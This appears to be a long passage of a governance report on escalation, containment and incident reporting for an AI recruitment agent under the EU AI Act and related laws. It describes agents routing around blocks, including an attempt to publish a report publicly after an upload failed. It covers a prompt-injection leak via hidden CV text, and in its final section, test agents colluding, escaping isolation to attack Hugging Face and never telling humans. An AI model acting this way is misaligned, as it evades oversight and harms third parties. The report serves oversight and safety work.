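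The employer must then suspend "the use of that system". It is unclear whether the employer could turn off only the scoring and let the agent keep extracting text from CVs. Pausing every step is safer because the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked steps as one system.

Banks that follow the governance rules in EU financial services law automatically fulfil the monitoring duty. This exception mentions only monitoring, so banks should assume that they still have to suspend a risky system.

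### From the alert to a closed case

Cybersecurity teams have used escalation procedures for decades. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the current advice of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as revision 3 of its Special Publication 800-61. It leaves out detailed instructions because these change too often and differ too much between organisations, so the hospital group would have to write its own.

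Suppose that at 10:12 on a Tuesday the gateway holds the rejection of a nurse because the licence register did not respond. The reviewer first triages the alert, quickly checking whether the problem is real and how soon it needs attention. The reviewer looks up the nurse's licence by hand and finds that it is valid, so the alert is genuine.

Nelson and colleagues recommend estimating severity and urgency at this point, and the two can differ. A gap in shortlisting rates is more serious than a wrong time for this afternoon's interview, but the wrong time needs attention sooner. They also advise against handling incidents in the order they arrive.

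To judge the severity, the reviewer has to find out how many other rejections have the same fault. The reviewer searches the log and finds 14 more that the gateway is holding for the same reason, and two that a recruiter released on Monday evening without checking. Two qualified nurses have received a wrong rejection, so the case, which looked trivial at 10:12, is now serious. Nelson and colleagues warn that if responders skip this search, the incident can continue elsewhere without anyone noticing.

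The list of severity factors includes the effect on operations and data, and how easily the organisation can recover. These factors also apply to an AI agent, but "threat actor characterization" does not help assess a silent register. The hospital group should add the number of applicants affected, the rights at stake and whether the applicants have already felt the effect.

The reviewer cannot reopen applications, so the case passes to the head of recruitment, who becomes responsible for it and has a fixed time to contain the fault. If nobody were responsible, the reviewer, the recruiter and the IT department might each assume that one of the others had called the register. The head of recruitment switches off the rejection tool for every copy of the agent.

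Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" for adding resources or time and "elevation" for involving higher management. Most people would call both escalation, but the distinction is useful here because checking 17 licences by hand requires two more recruiters and doesn't require a director's involvement.

At 14:00 the head of recruitment hands the case to a deputy. The handover note contains a summary, the 17 case numbers, what is switched off, and who must do what by when. Without the note, the deputy might see that the register is working again and turn the rejection tool back on.

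The group should keep the case open at that point, because the agent would make the same mistake in the next outage. It should close the case only after both nurses are back in the selection, the provider has changed how the agent treats a register that does not respond, and a test with the register offline has confirmed the repair.

The final record shows who made each decision, when, why and on what information, and which alternatives they rejected. It should include decisions to do nothing. As Janssen's criterion implies, it must also show that the decision-maker had the authority and enough time to intervene.

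### Four escalation levels for the recruitment agent

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends choosing the intervention for each type of alert. People can review low-priority alerts at a scheduled time. A high-priority alert might halt the agent until someone has looked at it, and a catastrophic malfunction may require shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

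The table turns this idea into a procedure for the hospital group. All its deadlines are design choices, not legal requirements. Everyone listed in the table may also use the emergency stop, which halts every copy of the agent.

| Level and trigger | First responder | Deadline | Power to act, besides the emergency stop | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One action that the gateway is holding or that is easy to correct | Alert reviewer | 4 working hours, or sooner if the action takes effect sooner | Release, correct or cancel the action | Level 2 if the fault affects a second applicant or the deadline passes |
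| 2. The same fault affects several applicants, but none has suffered harm yet | Recruiter on duty | 20 minutes | Remove a tool, pause sessions | Level 3 if someone has suffered harm or the deadline passes |
| 3. An applicant has suffered harm, or there is reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights | Head of recruitment or deputy | 15 minutes | Suspend use, reopen applications, restart the agent | Level 4 if the harm continues or the deadline passes |
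| 4. The agent keeps acting after a stop, or harm is spreading across hospitals | Software cuts all access; the IT manager on call takes over | At once for the software, 10 minutes for the manager | Revoke every credential, keep the agent offline | The group's management and the provider's emergency contact |

The 20- and 15-minute limits are based on the one-hour queue for outgoing rejections. If detection takes up to 5 minutes and freezing the queue takes another 5, that leaves 50 minutes. Two people responding in succession take at most 35 minutes, with a margin of 15.

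A gap in shortlisting rates needs a timetable in days rather than minutes. An analyst might get two working days to look for an innocent explanation, such as a job advertisement that attracted many unqualified applicants. If the analyst finds none, the case goes to level 3, and the group probably has enough reason to suspend use.

Stopping the agent should require less authority than restarting it. Nelson and colleagues want the organisation's policy to name the roles that may shut systems down, and they note that senior leaders may keep this decision for themselves when a service is critical. That restriction makes sense for a system that monitors patients. But if the recruitment agent rejects 600 people a day around the clock, an unnecessary one-hour stop delays about 25 rejections, so the group can let the most junior person in the table use the stop button.

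If the reviewer goes home at 18:00 without answering an alert and the agent keeps rejecting people until 8:00, 350 more applicants receive a decision in the meantime. The software must therefore never treat an unanswered alert as approval. It should escalate the alert automatically and turn off the affected tool if the last deadline also passes.

But holding a message can also do harm if it invites a candidate to an interview the next morning. For invitations, the system could by default call the recruiter automatically and, if that fails, offer the candidate a later slot. A simpler solution is to let the agent send messages only when someone is on duty.

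### Containment and its side effects

Containment stops a problem from spreading while people look for the cause. Each measure has side effects:

| Measure | Suitable for | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one action | A doubtful e-mail | The applicant waits; the agent may try another route |
| Remove a tool or credential | A fault in one tool | Other programs that share the credential fail; the agent may misread the failure |
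| Pause a session | A strange trace that someone needs to inspect | Other applicants in the session wait; earlier lookups go out of date |
| Stop all copies | A fault in the model, the system prompt or a shared tool | Recruiters have to process 1,000 applications a day by hand |
| Roll back to an earlier version or restore old data | A bad update or wrong database entries | Legitimate changes may disappear and old faults return; sent e-mails stay sent |

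In a case Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier blocked it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that new restrictions can push agents onto paths nobody anticipated. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The recruitment agent's gateway could similarly pause a session after three refusals.

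Removing a credential can recreate the hazard the group wants to contain. If someone cuts the agent's access to the licence register, every lookup fails, and the agent may conclude that none of the nurses has a licence, so the group must turn off rejections at the same time. Surapani and colleagues point out that the software that holds the credentials may be separate from the agent that chooses the action, so the group also needs to know where each credential is.

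Nelson and colleagues suggest allowing software to contain some incidents automatically, as long as people can also choose measures themselves. They also distinguish between emergency workarounds meant to last a few hours, temporary ones meant to last perhaps two weeks, and permanent solutions. An expiry date on each measure would prompt the group to decide whether to extend it, so that a tool doesn't stay switched off for months because everyone forgot about it.

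For a rollback, they recommend weighing speed, precision and reliability, for instance by restoring only the affected files. With case numbers, the group can correct two applications instead of restoring the whole database and losing a day's work. The group should also test the older version before rolling back, because that version may treat a silent register the same way.

Stopping all copies works only if people can take over. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents do more of their work. A recruiter who has not read CVs for a year is poorly prepared to take over from the agent, so the group could have its recruiters process the applications for one job by hand every quarter.

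### Why stopping halfway can do harm

Suppose the agent is working through 300 approved rejections. For each one, it closes the application in the database and then sends the rejection e-mail. Because the e-mails go out more slowly, the agent has closed 120 applications but sent only 80 e-mails when someone cuts its access. Forty applicants have been rejected without knowing it. If the agent restarts from the beginning, 80 people get a second rejection e-mail.

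This is why Article 14 requires a halt "in a safe state". An orderly stop lets the agent finish or reverse its work on the current applicants and then list what remains. If an orderly stop is impossible, a search of the log for closed applications without a message number can identify the 40 applicants. A unique number on each e-mail also lets the mail server reject duplicates after a restart.

An orderly stop is wrong when the agent's current step is causing harm. If the agent is reading sick-leave records, the group should cut its access immediately and repair any unfinished work afterwards. The provider therefore needs to build both kinds of stop, and the instructions should explain when to use each.

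The stop must also halt work the agent has already handed to other software, such as queued e-mails, scheduled jobs and sub-agents. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If it hadn't, stopping Claude alone might have left the deletions in the queue. The hospital group should therefore test its stop button while rejections are waiting to go out.

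### Approving every action or only exceptions

The group could try to avoid these problems by having a person approve every action. At 15 seconds each, 50,000 actions a day would take 208 hours, or 26 full-time reviewers. Approving only the 600 rejections, at two minutes each, would take 20 hours, or two and a half reviewers, which seems reasonable for decisions that are hard to undo.

Besides the cost, Kaptein and colleagues raise two objections to relying on approvals. The violation may already have happened, as when a recruiter approves an e-mail after the agent has read a sick-leave record. An attacker may also lead the agent to the approval request through steps that each look harmless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore have a policy request approval when the agent's steps so far call for it, and they want the reviewer to see the relevant context.

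The best measurements of approvals come from coding agents. Anthropic's paid testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so "approval fatigue", Anthropic's term for the loss of attention after many requests, explains only part of why they caught so few. They may have trusted the agent too much, paid little attention or lacked the knowledge to see the danger, but these causes cannot be separated from the experiment's results. Fewer requests would therefore help but would not make reviewers reliable.

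In the same data, a second check by a person would have added little. The automatic classifier let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so using both checks would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that people also struggle to recognise the commands that are hard for the software. A recruiter may be better at checking a rejection than a paid tester is at checking a computer command, but the employer should measure this before relying on it.

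People also avoid approval requests when they can. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed the permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Requiring a person to approve everything can therefore lead to fewer checks. Even if recruiters can't switch the requests off, they can approve them without reading them.

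Anthropic also compared real-use sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have used each for different work.

Review by exception has a weakness of its own, because no person sees what the detector misses. The May 2026 edition of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* describes a company that combines several kinds of review. Dayos, which sells business agents, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

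- For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, the agent acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- For about 30%, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer must approve it.
- For the remaining 10%, including security changes, the agent does nothing.

The case study gives no error rates, so it shows how to divide the work but not how safe the result is. Under a similar division, the recruitment agent could send routine interview times without approval, would need approval for every rejection and could not change its own permissions. A reviewer would also read a random sample of the routine e-mails.

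IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, with short, clear requests. For example, a recruiter should see "licence register did not respond" next to the proposed rejection, not the full log. For complex work, IMDA suggests letting the person edit the agent's plan instead of only accepting or refusing it.

IMDA also recommends regular audits of the oversight itself. To measure automation bias, the employer could have recruiters assess one application in twenty before they see the agent's score. If they reject a much smaller share of these applications than of comparable ones where they see the score first, the score is influencing them. The employer could then show recruiters every CV before its score.

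### When the provider sees the behaviour and the employer sees the effects

If the recruitment company hosts the agent, it sees the traces, the model version and the scores, while the employer sees the complaints, the empty interview slots and the nurse who turns out to have a licence. So either one can miss a problem that is obvious to the other.

When the agent rejected the nurses who had changed their surnames, each trace showed a lookup, an answer of "not confirmed" and a rejection, which looked normal to the provider. Only the complaints showed that something was wrong. Conversely, if a model update made the agent misread one foreign licence format, each of twenty employers might get one or two odd rejections a month and dismiss them, while the provider could find thirty identical errors. Nelson and colleagues note that service providers can often detect attacks sooner for this reason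 and may be able to protect other customers before the problem reaches them.

The employer's duty to suspend use depends on what the employer has reason to think. An employer that sees only a finished shortlist may never have reason to suspend use, even if the scores are faulty. A provider that shows employers only the shortlist would probably breach Article 14, because overseers could not detect anomalies.

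Even a willing provider may lack information if it rents the language model from another company. Punzi and colleagues found that such gaps make it harder for providers to show that they comply and for employers to oversee the system. IMDA advises companies to consider the limits on what they can see and control in an outside agent. In one of its case studies, the drug company MSD confines vendors' agents to the vendors' own platforms by default. The hospital group could similarly give the agent a copy of the few staff records it needs instead of access to the live database.

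The contract should state who passes on which alerts, how quickly, and who may stop which agents. Nelson and colleagues recommend specifying whether a service provider may deactivate a service immediately. The recruitment company should have that power if the fault is in the shared model. If only one employer has misconfigured its e-mail tool, stopping every customer's agent would delay thousands of applications unnecessarily.

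The employer must be able to stop the agent without the provider's consent and before anyone has explained the fault. If qualified nurses are receiving rejections, the employer can block the agent's e-mails at its own mail server while the recruitment company and the model's supplier look for the cause. Before anyone restarts the agent, the provider should confirm that the fault no longer appears in the traces, and the employer should confirm that the rejected nurses are back in the selection.

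## Reporting incidents to providers and authorities

The duty to report a fault depends on three legal tests: whether the agent presents a risk, whether a serious incident has occurred, and whether the agent caused it. A fault can therefore be serious for the hospital group without having to be reported to the authorities.

### From a risk to a serious incident

The first test is whether the agent presents a risk under Article 79(1), meaning that it could affect health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. An agent can meet this test without having caused any harm. An employer that suspends use because of such a risk must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale. Once the provider knows of the risk, Article 20(2) requires it to investigate the causes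 immediately and inform the authority too.

A serious incident requires actual harm. Under Article 3(49), an AI system's malfunction or another incident involving it counts if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
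- serious harm to property or the environment.

Of these harms, a recruitment agent is most likely to cause an infringement of fundamental rights, which is also the hardest to interpret. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The main aid to interpretation is the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which the Commission published in September 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but no final version appears to have been published by early December. Companies therefore have to work with a draft that does not bind courts or authorities.

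Unlike the other non-fatal harms, an infringement of fundamental rights law does not have to be "serious" to count under the Act. Taken literally, this would make the definition extremely broad. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so even the agent's mistake in treating the two nurses as unlicensed might count. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* avoids this by limiting reports to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". This limit is sensible, but it is not in the Act, and a court might reject it. The draft also gives no number for "large scale". A provider in doubt should probably report, since a short report takes much less work than defending a decision not to.

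Under the draft's but-for test, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The causal link can be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, a recruitment system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer then considers only the rest. The link therefore remains even when a recruiter makes the final choice.

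The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected errors by users. A recruiter's error in approving 300 rejections in 40 seconds is hardly unexpected, because Article 14 requires providers to take automation bias into account.

### A blocked attempt, a data leak and months of unfair rejections

If the agent tries to read a sick-leave record and the gateway blocks the query, this is not a serious incident, because nobody was harmed, and one blocked query hardly shows an unacceptable risk. The hospital group can tell the provider about it as part of ordinary monitoring. But if the provider then finds that an older gateway at five other employers would have let the query through, the agents there may well present a risk. In that case the provider must inform the authority, even though no record has leaked.

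A data leak is harder to classify. If the agent e-mails a confidential reference to the wrong applicant, the employer has a personal data breach under the GDPR. The leak also fits the wording of Article 3(49), because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, but it would not meet the draft's large-scale condition. A leak of 3,000 employees' sick-leave records probably would.

Months of discriminatory rejections are the clearest case of a reportable infringement, even though each log entry may look normal. The draft's examples of such infringements include a recruitment system that excludes candidates based on ethnicity or gender. The unequal treatment is itself the infringement, so the provider doesn't have to show that a particular candidate would have got the job.

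The agent in the earlier example marks applicants down for career gaps rather than for being women, but EU equality law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without a good justification. The hospital group might argue that its criterion is justified because recent ward experience matters for patient safety. A bias report can show selection rates of 5% and 10%, but a lawyer has to judge whether the criterion is justified. The group should contact the authority without waiting for that judgement, because the figures may already give it reason to consider that the agent presents a risk.

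### Who must tell whom, and how quickly

The table combines the time limits in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* with the employer's duties under Article 26(5). The 24-hour figures come from the draft guidance.

| Situation | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use may present a risk | Deployer | Provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay |
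| The deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authority | Immediately, which the draft interprets as 24 hours |
| The provider cannot be reached; in the draft, no answer within 24 hours | Deployer, in the provider's place | Authority | The limits below |
| Serious incident in general | Provider | Authority of the country where it occurred | 15 days |
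| Death of a person | Provider | Same authority | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider | Same authority | 2 days |

The 15 days are a maximum. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. If it finds the faulty scoring rule on day 3, it cannot wait until day 15.

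The two-day limit could easily apply to software that one company sells across Europe. Under Article 3(61), an infringement can be widespread if one operator commits it in at least three member states at once and harms the "collective interests of individuals". A faulty model update that disadvantages women at employers in Germany, France and Spain might qualify. The draft's examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions, so it is uncertain whether equal treatment of job applicants counts. But it fits the draft's explanation of the term as an interest that a group of people share, so a cautious provider would work to the two-day limit.

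Under the draft's 24-hour periods, the employer could take 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify the provider and then wait another 24 for an answer, which would use up the two-day limit. It should prepare its own report while it waits.

If a report is urgent, Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, followed by a complete one. The first report could identify the agent's version, the affected jobs and the measures the company has taken, and state that the number of applicants is still unknown.

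The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) requires providers whose systems the AI Office supervises to report incidents to that office instead of a national authority. The AI Office passes the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the applicants live. For these providers, the amendment also puts a breach of any applicable provision in the 3% band of fines, so a late incident report falls in that band.

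After a notification, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. Under the amended Article 77, that body can request the documentation it needs for its work through the market surveillance authority. Article 73 does not require anyone to inform the rejected applicants, who may never learn why they were turned down.

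### When the clock starts

The time limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. Neither the Act nor the draft defines awareness. The words "where applicable" probably refer to cases in which the employer has to report in the provider's place, but a stricter reading, in which the employer's knowledge starts the provider's time limit, is also possible.

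Under the GDPR, European data protection authorities treat a company as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data have been compromised, and they allow a short investigation first. If authorities applied the same approach to the AI Act, an automatic alert would not normally start the reporting period by itself, but the company would have to investigate it promptly.

Suppose the monthly bias check raises an alert on 1 March. An analyst rules out innocent explanations by 3 March, and the hospital group tells the provider on 4 March. Depending on which date counts, the 15 days end on 16, 18 or 19 March. The provider can avoid a dispute over the deadline by reporting by 16 March. If the two-day limit applied and ran from the alert, the analyst's work alone would take up the whole period, so the provider might have to send an incomplete report before the analysis is finished.

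If nobody opens the alert until June, the group could argue that it became aware only then, but the timestamp would still show that its software had the figures in March. An authority could then argue that the group was already aware in March, or that it breached its duty to monitor the agent. A careful company can use the same timestamp as evidence that no earlier warning existed.

The log should record separately when the software raised the alert, when a person opened it, when someone concluded that a serious incident was likely, and when the provider received the notice. A single "incident time" field would hide the delays that an authority is most likely to ask about.

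### Correcting the fault without destroying the evidence

Under Article 20(1), a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform the deployers concerned. For example, if one hospital discovers that the licence check fails nurses who have changed their surnames, and this makes the system non-compliant, the provider must tell its other customers.

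After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission.

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "altering" broadly. The factors it lists include software updates and configuration changes to the components involved, disabled monitoring tools, and modified log files. Even a well-meant correction to the system prompt could therefore be a problem if the provider overwrites the only copy of the old prompt.

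The provider can usually satisfy both articles by working in this order:

1. Stop the harmful action, preferably by pausing the agent or switching off the affected tool, and record the change.
2. Suspend automatic deletion for the affected cases, because the ordinary retention period may end during the investigation.
3. Copy the system prompt, tool list, permissions, detector settings and relevant logs, and record the exact model version. Get an outside timestamp for the copy's hash.
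4. Tell the authority which correction it plans and what it has preserved.
5. Make the correction and test it.

The ban in Article 73(6) concerns investigations, so it does not cover the first step, which pauses the agent to protect people. A strict reading of the draft might still require telling the authority beforehand, because the step changes a setting, but waiting to do so would be absurd if the agent were still leaking records.

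A provider that rents its language model cannot copy it, so the provider should ask the supplier to keep the old version available. In the meantime, the provider should run its fixed test applications on that version and store the results. If the supplier retires the version a week later, these results may be the only remaining evidence of how the model ranked people.

The employer has its own evidence, such as mail server logs and recruiters' approvals. The ban on alterations is addressed to the provider, but an employer that reports in the provider's place takes on the provider's duties and should preserve its systems in the same way.

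### One leak under several laws

Suppose hidden text in a CV exploits a flaw in the gateway and makes the agent e-mail the sick-leave records of 3,000 employees to an outside address. The hospital group discovers this at 9:00 on a Monday and immediately tells the recruitment company, which supplied the gateway as software for the group to install. Besides the AI Act, three other laws may apply:

- The GDPR requires the group to notify the data protection authority of the breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk.
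- NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires essential and important entities, which include many hospitals, to report significant incidents.
- The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products with digital elements. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

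If the employer were a bank, it would report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which replaces the NIS2 reporting duty for financial companies. The table assumes that the leak is serious enough to require a report under each law and that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply.

| Latest time | Law | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 13:00 | DORA, if a bank classified the leak as major at 9:00 | Initial notification to the financial supervisor, within 4 hours of classification and 24 hours of awareness |
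| Tuesday 9:00 | NIS2 | Hospital group's early warning to the national cybersecurity response team or authority |
| Tuesday 9:00 | Cyber Resilience Act | Recruitment company's early warning to the response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Tuesday 9:00 | AI Act, as the draft interprets it | Hospital group's notice to the provider, then to the market surveillance authority |
| Thursday 9:00 | GDPR | Hospital group's notification to the data protection authority, within 72 hours |
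| Thursday 9:00 | NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act | Fuller notifications to the same recipients as on Tuesday |
| Thursday 13:00 | DORA | Bank's intermediate report, 72 hours after the first one |
| Day 15, a Tuesday | AI Act | Recruitment company's report to the market surveillance authority |
| About a month later | NIS2 and DORA | Final reports |
| 14 days after a fix is available | Cyber Resilience Act | Final report on the exploited vulnerability |

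The hospital group needs to know by Thursday whose records leaked, long before the AI Act report is due. If the recruitment company hosts the traces, the contract should give the group access to them within hours. The company usually processes the data on the group's behalf, in which case the GDPR requires it to report a breach to the group without undue delay. If the leak is likely to put the employees at high risk, the group must also inform them.

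Article 73(9) removes some duplicate reports. If a provider of an Annex III system is already subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The leak is such an infringement, so the provider still has to report it. In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission promises to explain later how these laws overlap.

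No single reporting point covers all these duties. The Cyber Resilience Act's shared platform is only for reports under that act. A Commission proposal of November 2025, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, would create a common entry point for NIS2, GDPR, DORA and some other reports, and would set a 96-hour limit for reporting data breaches. Until such changes apply, companies have to file separately. They can draw every report from one internal record so that the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority receive the same figures, such as the number of employees involved.

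### Whether Article 73 already has any effect

Article 73, on incident reporting, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that guides often give and that artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Act's remaining provisions began to apply that day, except those the amendment had postponed. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX.

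It almost certainly has no practical effect yet, because it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. For Annex III systems such as the recruitment agent, it applies from 2 December 2027, as do the provider's duty to take corrective action under Article 20 and the employer's notice duty under Article 26(5).

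Any recruitment agent already on the market is currently exempt from Article 73, because Article 111(2) exempts such systems from "this Regulation", which means the whole Act apart from the prohibited practices. The exemption is a strong argument against applying Article 73 to these agents before the other duties begin, even if Article 6 merely describes a category that Article 73 could use. The Commission's draft guidance predates the amendment and does not address this question.

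The exemption can continue past 2027, so the provider of an older agent whose design stays the same may never have to report discriminatory rejections under Article 73. The GDPR has no such exemption, so a data leak can already trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline.

### The separate route for the largest models

The Act's incident reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk took effect in August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Models with systemic risk are the most capable ones, such as those that can run many different agents, and the Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of these models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and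 possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities without undue delay.

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only the EU and China had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

Article 55 sets no number of days, and the definition in Article 3(49) refers only to AI systems, not to models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may sign to help show that they comply, fills both gaps in Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter. Signatories normally send a first report within:

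- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harms, including infringements of fundamental rights.

They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has published a separate template for these reports, and act legal notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

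One incident can require reports by both routes. If a flaw in a rented model causes discriminatory rankings, the recruitment company reports the agent to the national authority, and the model's developer may have to report the model to the AI Office. The developer will often hear of the harm only from the recruitment company, so the contract between them should provide for such notices too.

### Near misses

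The draft guidance describes the reporting duty as an early warning system, but an event must lead to harm to count as a serious incident. If the gateway stops the agent from sending 3,000 sick-leave records to a stranger, the authority may never hear about it, even though the agent failed in the same way as in a real leak. The OECD, whose framework the Commission tries to follow, calls such an event an AI hazard and uses "incident" only for events that cause actual harm.

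Legal scholars have raised similar concerns about the largest models since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls for better information-sharing requirements. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The reports the Commission already had evidently did not answer those questions.

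In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission defends the narrow duty by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive reports of incidents that require no action. The figures invented for the hospital group illustrate this. The group's gateway stops about three forbidden queries and unapproved rejections a day, or roughly 1,100 a year. If 500 employers of that size reported each one, authorities would get about 550,000 reports a year from recruitment agents alone. Officials, like a reviewer with too many alerts, would struggle to find the few reports that mattered.

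But this objection applies only to reporting every near miss. A provider could report each new type of failure once and then send quarterly totals. For the recruitment company, that would mean four summaries a year and perhaps a handful of individual reports. NIS2 already allows companies to report near misses voluntarily, and EU aviation law requires reports of certain events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if nobody was hurt.

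Aviation law also protects people who report, and AI rules would need similar protection. Providers with better detectors find more near misses. If authorities or customers treated a high count as a sign of a bad product, providers would have a reason to look less carefully.

The Act covers some near misses through Article 79(1), because a provider must report an unacceptable risk even before it causes harm. Hundreds of blocked attempts to read sick-leave records might reveal such a risk, particularly if the gateway is the only safeguard. But the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, and an authority that does not know about the blocked attempts has little reason to check that decision.

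## What agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about logs and alerts

Authorities may never hear of most near misses, but a few agent incidents have become public in enough detail to show how logs, alerts and escalation worked. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Coding agents deleted two companies' production databases, one in July 2025 and one in April 2026.

None of these agents was a high-risk system covered by Article 12. Annex III lists neither hacking tests nor software development, and the Act exempts testing before a system or model goes on the market. Still, the people who responded to the incidents faced many of the same problems that an employer would face if its recruitment agent went wrong.

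### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In the test, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a secret code. The agents worked in closed environments without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve their task looked for other ways to pass. Many tried Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them all with software packages. They turned it into an unauthorized message board and used flaws in it to reach the internet.

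*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, through which they gained access to credentials, private data and source code.

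Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none did. A company therefore can't count on its agents to report one another.

### Early alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the problem. The table follows OpenAI's report, with times in UTC.

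| Date | What people or software noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | None mentioned in the report |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged a scan of the internal network; responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After Artifactory failed under heavy use, responders found that someone had gained administrator rights | OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
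| 19 July, 12:03 | The security tool flagged unusual account activity on Artifactory | Responders began stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Credentials that the agents had stored matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the failure was mainly one of escalation. Responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says its significance was still not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 and 6 July.

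The on-call staff's advice is easier to understand given that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so a network scan looks harmless. It would have been better to escalate when an agent crossed the boundaries of the test. Agents that should be isolated have no legitimate reason to exchange messages, however innocent the messages look.

The repair on 5 and 6 July removed the known flaws. Testing resumed on 7 July, but by 00:06 the next morning agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI's next alert came eleven and a half days after that, and more than eight days after the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face.

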